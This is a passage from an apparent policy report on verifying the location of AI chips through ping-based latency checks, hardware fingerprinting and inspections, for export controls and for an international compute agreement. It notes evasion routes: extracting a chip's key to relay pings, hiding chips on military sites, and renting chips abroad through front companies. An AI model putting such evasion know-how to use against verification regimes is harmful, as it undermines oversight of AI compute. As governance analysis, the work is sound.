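In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer than it is. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved server, but it can't locate a chip that answers late or not at all.

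To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings for most chips and a small number of inspections to follow up. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from another think tank, estimates that setting up the system of servers and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million.

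Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have serious limits. A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power and can't respond, so pings miss much of the journey on which chips disappear. A response also proves only that someone has the chip's private key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access might extract the key. The attacker could then presumably leave a small computer holding the key near the approved server and use the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

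A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Renting chips through the cloud is now the easiest way around the American limits, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule responds to this problem by restricting sales to some third-party data centers abroad and requiring licenses for five more countries.

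### What carries over to an agreement between consenting states

The smuggling figures are weak direct evidence of how many chips a party to an agreement could hide. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so vendors there could advertise online and talk to journalists. A Chinese government that had promised to declare every chip would have to close this market, or at least appear to. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time. Together the chips could complete a forbidden run in 4.4 days, but someone would first have to collect and connect them.

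A state is a much more capable opponent than a smuggler. It can extract keys in its own laboratories, order companies to falsify records, and put a data center inside a military base. The 25% detection rate assumed for smuggling would deter a state only if the penalty were more than three times its gain, and there is no strong reason to think states would be detected as often.

Export controls also have a more modest goal than a flat ban. Feldgoise considers it impossible to prevent all smuggling and says the aim is to find and disrupt the large rings. A policy meant to slow a rival down can succeed even if 10,000 chips are smuggled, but that many may cause a flat ban to fail.

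Location checks for the example agreement would need a different design from those for export controls, because they must be more precise. An exporter wants to know whether a chip has crossed a border, and a position accurate to 1,500 kilometers is often good enough. The parties to the agreement want to know whether a chip has moved from its declared building to an undeclared one a few kilometers away. With the host's consent, the Verifier can put its server inside the declared data center. An answer within 0.1 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 15 kilometers away, but current chips may be too slow to compute a signed answer in that time. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could be designed to run only when they are close enough to a trusted server. Militaries would object to location checks this precise.

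Pings cannot find a chip that was never registered. CSET's recommended combination of many cheap checks and a few inspections is therefore a good model for the first two of Koopmanschap and Barten's tasks, but it helps with the third only indirectly. Once the declared chips have responded to pings, intelligence services and inspectors can concentrate on the difference between what manufacturers sold and what the parties declared.

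Cloud rental is less of a problem if the agreement controls the chips themselves, because a monitored or licensed chip is subject to the same limits whoever rents it and wherever the customer is. But these limits don't cover chips in countries outside the agreement. A party could rent 100,000 chips in such a country through a front company and complete a forbidden run in 29 days without hiding anything on its own territory. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts cloud access for countries that haven't joined, and it restricts renting chips to those countries rather than from them. A two-state agreement would need the main chip-hosting countries to join, or at least to tell both parties who their large customers are.
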